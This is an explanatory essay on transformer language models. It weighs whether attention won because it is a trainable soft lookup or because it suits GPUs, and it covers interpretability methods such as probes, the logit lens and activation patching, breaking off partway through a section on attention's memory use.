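# Why transformers suit soft attention and GPUs, and whether deep next-token prediction produces useful internal abstractions

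## How a transformer is built, trained and examined

The transformer is the neural network design behind today's large language models. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced it as a system for machine translation. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic operations with adjustable constants, called weights, which an automatic procedure tunes until the outputs match a set of examples. A transformer alternates attention layers, which move information between positions in a text, with feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. The 2017 model had one half for the source sentence and another for the translation. GPT models and many other text generators keep only the second half. Researchers still dispute why this design displaced its predecessors and what forms inside it during training.

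### From a sentence to a prediction

Before a transformer processes the unfinished sentence "The Colosseum is in the city of", software cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens; BLOOM, an open multilingual model, has more than 250,000. The cuts do not always fall where a reader would put them. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a model from Meta, needs four tokens for "Colosseum" (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, *PatchLens*, 2026), so the seven words come to about ten tokens.

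Each token then gets a vector (a list of numbers), called its embedding, from a table. Vaswani and colleagues used vectors of 512 numbers, and large models can use tens of thousands. The 2017 model also adds a second vector that encodes the token's place in the sequence, because attention by itself takes no account of word order.

From here on every position has a running vector, the residual stream, to which each layer adds its output. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, write the update as

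$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + F_\ell(h_\ell)$$

where $h_\ell$ is the vector that enters layer $\ell$ and $F_\ell(h_\ell)$ is what the layer computes. (Attention also draws on the vectors at earlier positions, which this notation leaves out.) Unrolled, the formula makes the last vector the sum of the embedding and every layer's contribution. By convention one attention layer plus the feed-forward layer behind it counts as a single "layer" when people give a model's depth. The 2017 model had six in each half, and GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, has 96.

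*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel. The stream does no computing itself, and whatever one layer adds stays available to all later layers unless one of them subtracts it. A feed-forward layer typically has four times as many units ("neurons") as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the neurons that have added to the stream outnumber its dimensions by 100 to 1.

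At the last position of the example, the embedding of "of" contains nothing about the Colosseum. Elhage and colleagues show that a transformer with no layers could only reproduce statistics about neighbouring tokens, such as the fact that "Obama" often follows "Barack", so it would make the same guesses after every "of". Attention layers remove that limit. For each position, an attention layer computes a weighted average of information from that position and earlier ones, with weights that depend on the text, and adds the result to the stream. A causal mask blocks access to later tokens by setting their weights to zero.

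The feed-forward layer then works on each position alone:

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \max(0,\ xW_1 + b_1)\,W_2 + b_2$$

In the 2017 model, the feed-forward network uses the weights $W_1$ to expand 512 numbers to 2,048, sets the negative ones to zero, and uses $W_2$ to map the result back to 512. Both sets of weights are the same at every position but differ from layer to layer.

After the last layer, the network rescales the final vector (an operation called LayerNorm) and multiplies it by an unembedding matrix, $W_U$. The product is a list of scores, or logits, one for each entry in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. If the model has learned where the monument is, "Rome" gets the highest probability. To generate more text, software picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the text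 and runs the network again.

The network makes such a prediction at every position, not just the last. At "city" it computes probabilities for the next word, although the prompt already contains that word. This was one of the things that confused the thirteen philosophy graduate students at a workshop run by Lincroft and colleagues. A chat window doesn't show these earlier predictions, and someone who only wants the reply doesn't need them, but they are useful in training.

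### Training

Training needs a number that measures how bad a prediction was. Language models use the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

$$L = -\log p(\text{true token})$$

If the text continues with "Rome" and the model gave "Rome" a probability of 0.5, the loss is about 0.69 (with natural logarithms). At a probability of 0.01 it is about 4.6, and at 1 it is zero. Training minimises the average loss over all positions in all texts. The formula has no term for grammar, geography or tidy internal structure. Alain and Bengio (2016) make the general point in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* that the loss acts directly on the last layer, and any convenient arrangement of information in the middle layers is a by-product.

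The procedure that lowers the loss is gradient descent. For every weight it computes the derivative of the loss, meaning how much the loss would rise or fall if that weight changed slightly, and then moves the weight a small step in the direction that reduces the loss:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta}$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights and $\eta$ for the step size. Vaswani and colleagues used Adam, a common variant that adapts the step for each weight. The chain rule gives the derivative for each weight by multiplying together the derivatives of all the operations between that weight and the loss, so every operation has to be differentiable. If one operation has a derivative of zero, the product is zero, and training stops changing any weight that affects the loss only through that operation.

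An ordinary database lookup doesn't provide a useful derivative for training. Suppose a network compared "of" with every earlier token and fetched information only from the best match. A slight change in the scores would nearly always leave the best match the same, so the derivative would be zero and the network could not learn from it which token to fetch. A weighted average over all the tokens changes slightly whenever the scores do, which gives the network a derivative to learn from. Small departures from smoothness do no harm. For example, the function $\max(0, x)$ in the feed-forward layer has a kink at zero but a usable slope everywhere above it.

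Training uses the predictions at every position. The whole text is known in advance and the causal mask hides the later tokens, so one pass over 1,000 tokens yields nearly 1,000 predictions, each with its own loss. Vaswani and colleagues trained their smaller English–German model on eight GPUs for 100,000 steps of about 25,000 target tokens each. That came to about 2.5 billion predicted tokens in twelve hours, many of them repeats from the same 4.5 million sentence pairs.

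### Recurrent networks and GPUs

The design that transformers displaced works through a text in order. A recurrent network keeps a state, a vector of fixed size, and updates it with each new token:

$$s_t = f(s_{t-1}, x_t)$$

By the time such a network reaches the final "of", that one vector holds everything it has retained about "Colosseum" and the rest of the text. This saves memory, because the state is the same size after a million tokens as after ten. But old and new information must share the same limited space, whereas a transformer can keep separate vectors for every earlier token.

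For training, the order of work matters as much as the size of the state. A recurrent model cannot begin step 500 until it has finished step 499. Vaswani and colleagues called this the fundamental constraint of recurrent models, because the work within one text cannot be spread over many processors. With long sequences, memory runs out before processing more texts in parallel can make up for this. A transformer can process all positions in a layer at once, and only the layers have to run in order. This advantage applies to text that already exists. When a transformer generates new text, it also has to produce one token after another, according to Aalto University's course page *Transformers*.

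A graphics processing unit, or GPU, is built for parallel work. A modern one is essentially a large set of cores that specialise in matrix multiplication, connected to a block of memory. *How to Think About GPUs*, a chapter of Google's textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, lists 132 such cores in Nvidia's H100 and 148 in its B200. Even though the memory is fast for its kind, it is slower than the arithmetic. Memory cells take tens of nanoseconds to respond, while transistors switch in less than one, according to the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. A core waiting for data sits idle, and TU Berlin's *GPU Architecture for the Programmer* identifies memory as what limits the speed of most scientific workloads. A computation therefore suits a GPU if it splits into many independent pieces and does a lot of arithmetic on each number it fetches.

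### Abstractions, and the instruments for finding them

A model could complete the Colosseum sentence from a memorised string. It could also compute, somewhere in its middle layers, a variable for the city where a landmark stands, and use that variable for the Louvre too, and for questions about which language the ticket sellers speak. Its output on this one sentence would be the same either way. The city variable would be an abstraction, meaning an internal variable that represents something more general than the tokens in the input and that the network reuses across different inputs.

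People who call such abstractions useful may mean useful to the model, on tasks it was not trained for, or useful to people who want to find the variable, name it and perhaps change it. Sebastian Raschka uses the idea in the first sense in *What are the main factors that have contributed to the success of transformers?*, where he writes that predicting missing words forces a network to learn general representations, which further training can then adapt to many tasks.

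A model might use a variable that is spread over thousands of dimensions in a form nobody can decode, and a researcher might find a tidy variable that has no effect on the output. Elhage and colleagues expect that when one computation has many equivalent descriptions, the most readable and the most efficient will probably differ. They were writing about the equations people use to describe transformers, but training optimises only for low loss, so there is little reason to expect it to favour readable representations.

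The simplest tool for examining a network is the probe, a small model trained to predict a chosen property from the network's activations (the numbers it computes on a given input). Alain and Bengio used linear classifiers of the form $\mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b)$ as probes and trained them without changing the network. In ResNet-50, an image recognition network, a probe on the raw pixels misclassified 99% of test images, while a probe on the last block misclassified 31%. The deeper layers cannot contain more information about the picture than the pixels do, but they present it in a form that a linear classifier can use more easily. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion printed as raw computer code, which still contains the image but in a form that people can't quickly recognize. The user of a probe has to choose the property beforehand and supply labelled examples.

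The logit lens needs no labels. It decodes a middle layer as if it were the last, using the model's own unembedding matrix:

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LayerNorm}(h_\ell)\,W_U$$

This amounts to setting the contributions of all later layers to zero. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, the prompt is about the Eiffel Tower, and the lens applied to layer 20 at the token "Tower" ranks "France" first and "Paris" third. Different layers may encode the same thing in different ways, so the tuned lens of Belrose and colleagues adds a small trained correction at each layer.

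Both methods show what information someone can read from an activation, but the network may not use that information. Researchers can test whether it does with a causal intervention, in which they change an activation and observe whether the output changes as the interpretation predicts. In the usual form, activation patching, they run the model on a source prompt and save its activations, then run it on a similar prompt and overwrite a chosen activation with the saved one. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) give a recipe in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. When Lincroft and colleagues copy the layer-20 vector at "Tower" into the run on the Colosseum sentence, the prediction changes from "Rome" to "Paris".

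The source prompt determines what such an experiment can locate. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest using the same Colosseum sentence in Italian to find where the model stores the language, and replacing "in the city of" with "in the country of" to find what determines which fact it recalls. Copying an activation from a run that gives the right answer into one that does not tests whether the activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying in the opposite direction tests whether it is necessary.

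Sparse autoencoders were developed to deal with crowding in the residual stream. If a vector carries many more features (directions or patterns that correspond to some property of the input or task) than it has dimensions, each of its numbers will mix several features. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rewrite activations as sums of a few items from a large learned dictionary. Training uses no labels, so people have to work out afterwards what each item stands for, usually by reading the texts on which it is active.

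### The two disputes

Researchers disagree about why transformers displaced recurrent networks. Some credit attention, a lookup over the whole text that gradient descent can train. Others credit transformers' ability to keep GPUs busy during training, and think another design with the same ability might have done as well. They also disagree, separately, about what forms inside the model. Some think training many layers to predict the next token produces abstractions that the model reuses and that people can find. Others expect a mass of heuristics that only look like abstractions.

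The disputes are linked by how a transformer divides its work between parallel and sequential steps. A transformer can process all positions in a layer at once, which made it practical to train on trillions of tokens, and any abstractions in current models arose from training on that scale. But the same design gave up the recurrent network's chain of sequential steps, which grows with the text. GPT-3 has 96 layers between a token and a prediction whether the prompt is seven words or a long proof, so anything it works out in a single pass has to fit within those layers.

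## The case that attention won because it is a trainable lookup

Three years before the transformer, neural machine translators used two recurrent networks. An encoder compressed the source sentence into one fixed-size vector, and a decoder wrote the translation from that vector. Translation quality fell quickly as sentences grew longer.

Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, suspected that the single vector was the bottleneck. Their system keeps a separate vector $h_j$ for every source word. Before it writes target word $i$, it takes a weighted average of all of them:

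$$c_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} h_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(e_{ij})}{\sum_k \exp(e_{ik})}$$

A small neural network computes the score $e_{ij}$ by comparing the decoder's current state with $h_j$, and the softmax turns the scores into weights. Gradient descent trains this network together with the rest of the translator, without labels showing which French word corresponds to which English one.

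They trained both designs on the same English–French data, with sentences of up to 50 words, and compared them by BLEU, which scores overlap with human translations from 0 to 100. The old design scored 17.82 and the new one 26.75. The new design scored 21.50 even when trained only on sentences of up to 30 words. The old design's scores dropped steeply as sentences got longer, while the new one's held up even past 50 words. One test sentence, about a doctor's right to admit patients, ends with "based on his status as a health care worker at a hospital". The old design translated the first part correctly but then based the right on the doctor's "état de santé", or state of health.

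The new encoder was also larger than the old one. It read the sentence in both directions, with 1,000 units each way, while the old one had 1,000 units in total. Its size may account for some of the gain, but doesn't obviously explain why the gain was largest on long sentences.

### Addresses, keys and values

A month later, *Neural Turing Machines* (Graves, Wayne and Danihelka, 2014) made the comparison with computer memory explicit. Its network has a table of 128 rows that it can write to as well as read. An ordinary computer reads one address at a time, but this network reads every row at once in different proportions, so that every step has a derivative. The paper calls this a "blurry" read. To find a row, the network produces a key vector, measures its similarity to each row and puts the similarities through a softmax.

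One of their tests was associative recall. The network saw a short list of items, then one of those items again, and had to output the item that came next in the list. It learned this within about 30,000 training episodes, while an LSTM, the standard recurrent network of the time, had not fully learned it after a million. When Graves and colleagues examined the memory, they found that the network looked up the stored copy of the repeated item by its content and then moved one place along. Transformers learn much the same procedure.

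Both of these systems return the same vector they use for matching. *Key-Value Memory Networks for Directly Reading Documents* (Miller, Fisch and colleagues, 2016) separated the two. For the fact that Ridley Scott directed *Blade Runner*, the key contains the film and the relation "directed by", and the value contains "Ridley Scott". Separating them makes sense because the words that help find a fact are usually those in the question, while the useful thing to return is the answer. On about 100,000 questions about films, the split raised accuracy from 78.5% to 93.9% when the memory was a database of facts, and from 69.9% to 76.2% when the network used Wikipedia articles instead. The network could also add the retrieved value to the query and search again, much as each transformer layer adds its output to the residual stream.

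Gulcehre, Chandar and colleagues (2016) made a similar split at about the same time in *Dynamic Neural Turing Machine with Continuous and Discrete Addressing Schemes*, giving each memory cell one vector for its address and another for its content. Miller and colleagues still chose by hand what went into the keys and values, whereas a transformer learns this in training.

### The attention formula

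Vaswani and colleagues write attention as

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q, K, V) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Each row of $Q$ is a query, a vector that represents the information to retrieve for one position. Each row of $K$ is a key, a vector that queries are matched against, and each row of $V$ is a value, the information retrieved from that position. The network computes $Q$, $K$ and $V$ by multiplying the vectors in the residual stream by three learned matrices, $W^Q$, $W^K$ and $W^V$. The scores are the entries of $QK^T$, the dot products of every query with every key. ($K^T$ is $K$ with rows and columns swapped.) The number $d_k$ is the length of each key, 64 in the 2017 model. The softmax normalizes each row separately, so each position gets its own set of weights, and multiplying by $V$ gives the weighted averages of the values.

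The causal mask sets the score of every later token to minus infinity before the softmax, so the remaining weights still sum to one.

If interpreting a verb requires information from both its subject and its object, a single set of attention weights can only return a mixture of the two. Vaswani and colleagues therefore ran eight attention operations, called heads, side by side in each layer, each with its own three matrices. The layer joins the eight outputs end to end and multiplies them by one more learned matrix. With total computation held constant, a model with one head scored 24.9 BLEU on English–German development data, compared with 25.8 for eight heads and 25.4 for 32. The score may have dropped at 32 heads because each key then had only 16 numbers for matching.

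### Why a soft lookup can learn

Take one query and three earlier tokens with scores of 4, 1 and 0, already scaled. To keep the arithmetic short, let the values be the single numbers 10, 20 and 30. The exponentials of the scores are about 54.6, 2.7 and 1, which gives weights of 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. The output is

$$o = 0.936 \times 10 + 0.047 \times 20 + 0.017 \times 30 \approx 10.81$$

with the weights unrounded. This is close to a lookup that returns the best match, 10, but the other two tokens still contribute a little.

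For training, the important quantity is how the output changes when a score changes. Write $a_i$ for the weights, $s_i$ for the scores and $v_i$ for the values. Raising $s_i$ increases $a_i$ and takes weight from every token in proportion to what it already has, and the two effects combine into

$$\frac{\partial o}{\partial s_i} = a_i\,(v_i - o)$$

| Score | Weight | Value | Change in output per unit of score |
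|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.936 | 10 | −0.76 |
| 1 | 0.047 | 20 | +0.43 |
| 0 | 0.017 | 30 | +0.33 |

Suppose the right answer was 20. With half the squared error as the loss and a step size of 0.1, one step of gradient descent on the scores changes them to about 3.30, 1.39 and 0.30, and the output moves to 12.07. (In a real network the step changes $W^Q$ and $W^K$, which changes the scores.) A hard lookup would have returned exactly 10, with a derivative of zero for all three scores, so the gradient would not have shown that the second token was the better choice.

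The third score also rises, because more weight on 30 pulls the average towards 20. When each value is a single number, two wrong tokens can easily average to the right value. This is much harder when each value has 64 numbers.

Because the derivative contains the factor $a_i$, a token whose weight is almost zero gets almost no training signal, however useful its value would be. This is the reason for dividing the scores by $\sqrt{d_k}$. If the components of queries and keys are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$, so with keys of 64 numbers two unscaled scores will typically differ by about 11. The softmax would then give one token roughly 80,000 times the weight of the other. After division by 8, the typical difference is about 1.4 and the ratio about 4 to 1. Vaswani and colleagues only suspect that vanishing gradients are why unscaled dot products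 had done worse with long keys, but the formula above fits their suspicion.

Hard lookups can also be trained, but with more effort. In *Show, Attend and Tell*, Xu, Ba and colleagues (2015) built both kinds into a system that writes captions for photographs. The system divides each picture into 196 regions and does a lookup over them before writing each word. The soft version takes a weighted average of all the regions and trains by ordinary gradient descent. The hard version uses the weights as probabilities to pick one region at random. A random pick can't be differentiated, so they trained this version with REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning method that makes a choice more likely if the result was better than usual and less likely if it was worse. Its gradient estimates are noisy, so they subtracted a running average of past results, added a term that rewarded spread-out weights and,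 half of the time, replaced the random pick with the soft average.

The hard version then got slightly better results on most measures. On the COCO dataset it scored 25.0 on four-word BLEU against 24.3 for the soft version, although the soft version scored higher on METEOR, another caption metric, by 23.9 to 23.0. A hard lookup can therefore be trained, and it isn't obviously worse at the task. The soft version is easier to train because it needs no special methods, and this probably matters more as the number of lookups grows. The captioning system made one choice per word, but the decoder of the 2017 transformer has six layers, each with eight heads that attend to the translation so far and eight that attend to the source sentence. With hard lookups it would make 96 random choices per token, and REINFORCE would have to estimate from the final result which of them had helped.

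Bahdanau and colleagues had given another reason to prefer soft weights. To translate "the man" into "l'homme", a system needs both English words to write "l'", because the choice between *le*, *la*, *les* and *l'* depends on the next word. A lookup that returns only "the" doesn't provide enough information to make that choice, however well it was trained.

### What the transformer added

Attention also shortens the path that derivatives travel during training. In a recurrent network, a derivative from token 500 passes back through every intermediate step before it reaches token 1, while an attention layer connects the two tokens directly. Vaswani and colleagues argue that shorter paths make long-range dependencies easier to learn. They count the path between any two positions as constant in length for an attention layer and proportional to the length of the text for a recurrent layer.

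By 2017, however, many recurrent translation systems already used attention, so a trainable lookup cannot by itself explain why the transformer displaced them. Google's earlier system, which was one of these, scored 24.6 BLEU on English–German in the comparison by Vaswani and colleagues. The smaller transformer scored 27.3 with about a seventh of the estimated training computation. The transformer removed recurrence, which allowed parallel training, and also made lookups the only way for information to move between positions, in every layer. The comparison doesn't show how much each change contributed.

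The case for the lookup therefore depends on whether many layers of lookups can do something that a recurrent network with one lookup could not easily do. The best-studied example is the induction head, which needs two attention layers.

### Induction heads

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) uses the opening of *Harry Potter* as one of its examples. The name "Dursley" appears there several times, and the tokenizer splits "Dursleys" into "D", "urs" and "leys". Suppose the name has appeared once and the text has now reached "urs" again. In the earlier layer, a head at every position copies information about the previous token, so the position of the first "leys" now stores the fact that "urs" came before it. In the later layer, the induction head at the new "urs" forms a query that matches any position whose previous token was "urs". It attends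 to the first "leys" and copies it, which raises the probability that "leys" comes next.

Induction heads follow a simple rule: if A was followed by B earlier in the text, B becomes more likely after the next A. The rule works for any pair of tokens, including random ones that never appeared together in training, so it isn't a stored table of common word pairs. It also causes characteristic mistakes. After two instances of "Mrs Dursley", a model with induction heads becomes worse at predicting "Potter" after the next "Mrs", because the rule makes "D", the start of "Dursley", more likely.

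A single attention layer can't do this in the ordinary design, because the keys at "leys" would contain nothing about the token before it. Olsson and colleagues turned that into an experiment. They changed the keys so that each could blend in the previous position's key:

$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + \big(1 - \sigma(\alpha)\big)\,k_{j-1}$$

Here $\sigma(\alpha)$ is a number between 0 and 1 that each head learns. They measured in-context learning as how much lower the loss is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. Ordinary one-layer models never developed much in-context learning. One-layer models with the blended keys did, and deeper models with blended keys developed it earlier in training than ordinary deeper models.

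In ordinary models with two or more layers, the gap in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens grew from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms) in a short window between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. Induction heads appeared in the same window. In small models made only of attention layers, removing these heads eliminated nearly all of the in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues had no removal experiments for their largest models, and they call the evidence for those models correlational. They also mention that the models may have learned at this point how to combine layers in general, and that induction heads may have been only one of several results.

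Later work adds some causal evidence for somewhat larger models. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested three language models on made-up token sequences and set the output of all their induction heads to zero. The models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights fell to chance, while the 3-billion-weight model got much worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of randomly chosen other heads made little difference. The task required models to find patterns in the context, so the experiment doesn't measure how much ordinary text prediction depends on induction heads.

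I think the strongest evidence for the lookup account is that gradient descent produces a general retrieval procedure that nobody specified, once the architecture allows one lookup to supply the keys for another.

### Three theories of the same formula

Attention resembles several older techniques, and each comparison accounts for a different part of the formula. In statistics, Nadaraya–Watson regression estimates an unknown value at a point $q$ by averaging the known values $y_i$ at other points $x_i$, with more weight on nearby ones:

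$$\hat f(q) = \frac{\sum_i K(q, x_i)\, y_i}{\sum_j K(q, x_j)}$$

The function $K$, called a kernel, measures closeness. The formula is exactly attention when the points are the keys, the known values are the attention values, and $K(q,k) = \exp(q \cdot k/\sqrt{d_k})$. Tsai, Bai and colleagues (2019) used this comparison in *Transformer Dissection* to design attention variants with other kernels.

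In the kernel reading, the scaling controls the kernel's width. The online explainer *Attention* describes how a narrow kernel returns the value of the nearest key and a wide one returns something close to the overall mean. The kernel reading also gives a reason for using the softmax, because its weights are the only ones that maximise the average score plus a fixed multiple of the entropy (a measure of how spread out the weights are). Ordinary kernels are symmetric, so $a$ is as close to $b$ as $b$ is to $a$. Attention has separate matrices for queries and keys, and *Transformers are Deep Infinite-Dimensional Non-Mercer Binary Kernel Machines* (2021) proves that it can learn asymmetric kernels too. A pronoun can therefore match a noun strongly without the noun matching the pronoun.

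A second comparison is with Hopfield networks, a model of associative memory from 1982 that recovers a stored pattern from a damaged copy. The network assigns an energy to every possible state, with low points at the stored patterns, and moves downhill from wherever it starts. *Hopfield Networks is All You Need* (2020) gives a version for continuous vectors. If the columns of $X$ are the stored patterns and $\xi$ is the current state, its energy is, up to constants,

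$$E(\xi) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\xi^T\xi - \log \sum_i \exp(x_i^T \xi)$$

The blog post *An Energy-Based Perspective on Attention Mechanisms in Transformers* derives the update in a few lines. The gradient of the energy is $\xi - X\,\mathrm{softmax}(X^T\xi)$, and a downhill step of size one gives

$$\xi_{\text{new}} = X\,\mathrm{softmax}(X^T \xi)$$

The state is the query, and the stored patterns are both the keys and the values. *Modern Hopfield Networks with Continuous-Time Memories* (2025) notes that multiplying the scores by $1/\sqrt{d}$ gives single-head attention without learned projections.

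This reading also gives an estimate of capacity. A classical Hopfield network can store about $0.14d$ patterns of $d$ binary numbers each, or about nine for $d = 64$. With an exponential in the energy, the capacity rises to about $2^{d/2}$, or over four billion for $d = 64$. That makes it less surprising that a short query can pick one token out of thousands. The larger figure doesn't carry over directly to transformers, because their scaling softens the softmax and their keys are not random binary patterns. *Sparse and Structured Hopfield Networks* (2024) points out that the softmax prevents exact retrieval and can leave the network in unwanted in-between states.

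The third comparison is with sparse distributed memory, which Pentti Kanerva proposed as a biologically plausible model of memory. It writes each pattern to many storage locations near the pattern's address, and reads by pooling the locations near the query. The number of locations shared by the query and the original address falls roughly exponentially with the distance between them. Bricken and Pehlevan (2021), in *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory*, show that attention closely approximates this process under certain conditions on the data, and report that GPT-2 meets them. The exponential weights in this model follow from how it stores patterns, rather than being chosen by hand.

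All of this theory came after the transformer had succeeded. Most of it concerns the formula and would be just as true if transformers had failed, so it explains what attention can do better than why attention won.

### Heads that do not behave like a dictionary

A dictionary can return nothing when a word is missing, but softmax attention weights have to sum to one even when no earlier token is relevant. In trained language models, many heads put most of their weight on the first token for long stretches of text, whatever that token is. Researchers call such tokens attention sinks. The usual explanation is that the value at the sink is close to zero, so when no other token is relevant, a head can put its weight there and add almost nothing to the residual stream.

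Translation researchers had faced a similar need before. Older systems that aligned words one to one used a special "null" entry for words with no counterpart, and Bahdanau and colleagues saw not needing one as an advantage of soft alignment. The soft captioning system of Xu and colleagues used a learned number that could scale down the whole result of a lookup. The standard transformer formula has neither a null entry nor such a scaling factor, and an attention sink looks like a substitute that emerges during training.

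Other heads do retrieve something, but they select it by position. The first head in the induction circuit reads the previous token, whatever it is. Graves and colleagues had found that their network needed addressing by location as well as by content for some kinds of generalisation. So "dictionary" describes only some of what heads do, and a large attention weight is poor evidence of a useful retrieval. The argument about training still holds, because the same derivative can train a head to match content, read a fixed position or do nothing.

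Attention weights also don't fully show what a model relies on, although Bahdanau and colleagues, Xu and colleagues, and Vaswani and colleagues all presented maps of them as a way to see this. In the example with values of 10, 20 and 30, an output of 20 could come from putting all the weight on the second token or from splitting it equally between the first and third, so very different maps can produce the same output. A large weight on a value near zero also contributes little. After a few layers, the vector at one position contains information from many others, so weight on a position isn't the same as weight on the word there. Removing a head and measuring the loss, as Olsson and colleagues did in their small models, is a better test of whether the model depends on that head.

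## The case that attention won because it suits GPUs

By 2017, recurrent translation models already used attention, a trainable lookup. People who credit hardware for the transformer's success therefore emphasize that it removed recurrence, the chain of steps from each token to the next. This lets a GPU process all the tokens in a training text at once, so a laboratory with a fixed budget can train a bigger model on more text. In this account, attention succeeded mainly because it moves information between positions without requiring the GPU to process them in sequence.

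### Training on every position at once

In training, a transformer can compute a loss at every position in one pass over a text because its input is the true text rather than its own predictions. If the text is "The Colosseum is in the city of Rome", an untrained model will predict badly after "The", but the next position still receives the true word "Colosseum", so no prediction depends on an earlier one.

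A classical recurrent network has the same text in advance, and it can even multiply all the embeddings by its input weights in one go. It still has to update its state in order, because each state depends on the previous one through a nonlinear function. (Some newer recurrent layers use a linear update, which does allow parallel training.)

Vaswani and colleagues compared attention with recurrent layers and convolutions. A convolution combines each position with its nearest neighbours, using the same weights at every position. The entries leave out constant factors, and $n$ is the number of tokens, $d$ the length of the vectors and $k$ the width of the convolution's window.

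| Layer | Arithmetic | Steps that must run in order | Longest path between two tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | $n^2 d$ | 1 | 1 |
| Recurrent | $n d^2$ | $n$ | $n$ |
| Convolutional | $k n d^2$ | 1 | $\log_k n$ |

For a sentence of 50 tokens and vectors of 512 numbers, $n^2d$ is about 1.3 million and $nd^2$ is about 13 million. On typical sentences, attention therefore needed less arithmetic as well as fewer sequential steps. It needs more arithmetic once the text has more tokens than each vector has numbers.

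The larger of the 2017 models trained for 3.5 days on eight P100 GPUs. It scored 28.4 BLEU on English–German translation, over 2 points above the best earlier result, including ensembles of several models. On English–French it scored 41.8 (41.0 in one passage of the paper) and used about a sixth of the estimated training computation of Google's recurrent system, which scored 39.92.

That estimate effectively measures GPU time. Vaswani and colleagues multiplied the training time by the number of GPUs and by a fixed speed for each type of GPU, so time a GPU spent waiting for data counts as time spent computing. A design could get a low figure because it needs less arithmetic or because it wastes less of the chip's capacity, and the comparison doesn't show which.

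The same results pose a problem for the hardware explanation, because parallel training was evidently not enough by itself. ConvS2S, a translation system built from convolutions, also processes all positions in parallel, but it scored 25.16 on English–German with about three times the estimated computation of the smaller transformer, which scored 27.3.

However, hardware also influenced the attention formula itself. Vaswani and colleagues write that the dot product and Bahdanau and colleagues' small scoring network have similar theoretical complexity, but that the dot product is much faster in practice because it can use highly optimised matrix multiplication code. The lookup that won was therefore chosen for speed on existing machines, so the two explanations overlap more than their supporters tend to admit.

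### How many operations per byte

Whether a GPU stays busy depends largely on arithmetic intensity, the number of arithmetic operations a computation performs per byte it moves to or from memory. NVIDIA's *GPU Performance Background User's Guide* compares arithmetic intensity with the chip's ratio of operations per second to bytes per second. If the arithmetic intensity is lower than the chip's ratio, the arithmetic units spend part of their time waiting for memory. An A100, NVIDIA's main data-centre chip of 2020, can do 312 trillion 16-bit operations and move about 2 trillion bytes per second, so a computation must do about 153 operations per byte to keep it busy. The newer B200 can do 2,250 trillion operations and move about 8 trillion bytes per second, which raises the requirement to about 280.

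Now suppose a layer multiplies $n$ token vectors by a weight matrix of 4,096 × 4,096, with every number stored in two bytes. Each token takes $4096^2$ multiplications and about as many additions. The GPU has to read the weights and $n$ input vectors and write $n$ output vectors. The formula in NVIDIA's *Matrix Multiplication Background User's Guide* then gives

$$I(n) = \frac{2 \cdot n \cdot 4096^2}{2\,(4096^2 + 2 \cdot 4096\,n)} = \frac{2048\,n}{n + 2048}$$

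| Vectors multiplied at once | Operations per byte | Highest possible share of B200 peak speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.4% |
| 128 | 120 | 43% |
| 512 | 410 | 100% |
| 8,192 | 1,638 | 100% |

The GPU reads the same 34 megabytes of weights whether it processes one vector or 8,192, but it uses each weight once in the first case and 8,192 times in the second. Real speeds will be lower than those in the table, because the calculation assumes that the GPU reads each number only once and always has enough work to fill its cores.

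Most other operations in a neural network have low arithmetic intensity at any size. According to NVIDIA, the function $\max(0,x)$ performs about 0.25 operations per byte and layer normalisation fewer than 10. Most of these operations also can't use the units built for matrix multiplication, and Dao (2023) calculates in *FlashAttention-2* that an operation outside those units takes 16 times as long on an A100. A transformer suits the chip because it does nearly all its arithmetic in large matrix products.

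A recurrent network can improve on the first row of the table by processing many texts side by side. With 512 texts, each step multiplies the weights by 512 vectors and reaches the same 410 operations per byte as a transformer with 512 tokens. On one GPU with enough memory, the recurrent network could then keep the matrix units just as busy. But training has to keep intermediate results from every step until it has computed the derivatives, so long texts fill the memory quickly.

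The difference grows with the number of GPUs. Suppose 1,000 GPUs each hold a copy of the model and each needs 512 vectors at a time. A transformer can get these from 512,000 tokens per update of the weights. A recurrent network needs 512,000 separate texts, and if each has 8,192 tokens, one update uses about 4.2 billion tokens. A training run on 300 billion tokens, about the size of GPT-3's, would then have only about 70 updates, while the smaller 2017 transformer had 100,000. Engineers could reduce the tokens per update by cutting the texts into shorter pieces or by dividing each copy of the model among several GPUs. Still, the recurrent design does worst with long texts and large clusters, and companies use both to train large language models.

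### Attention without the table of scores

A standard implementation of attention makes poor use of a GPU. It multiplies queries by keys and writes the resulting table of scores to memory. It then reads the table back to compute the softmax, writes the weights to memory, and reads those again to average the values. For 8,192 tokens, the table has 67 million entries per head, and the softmax performs only a few operations on each.

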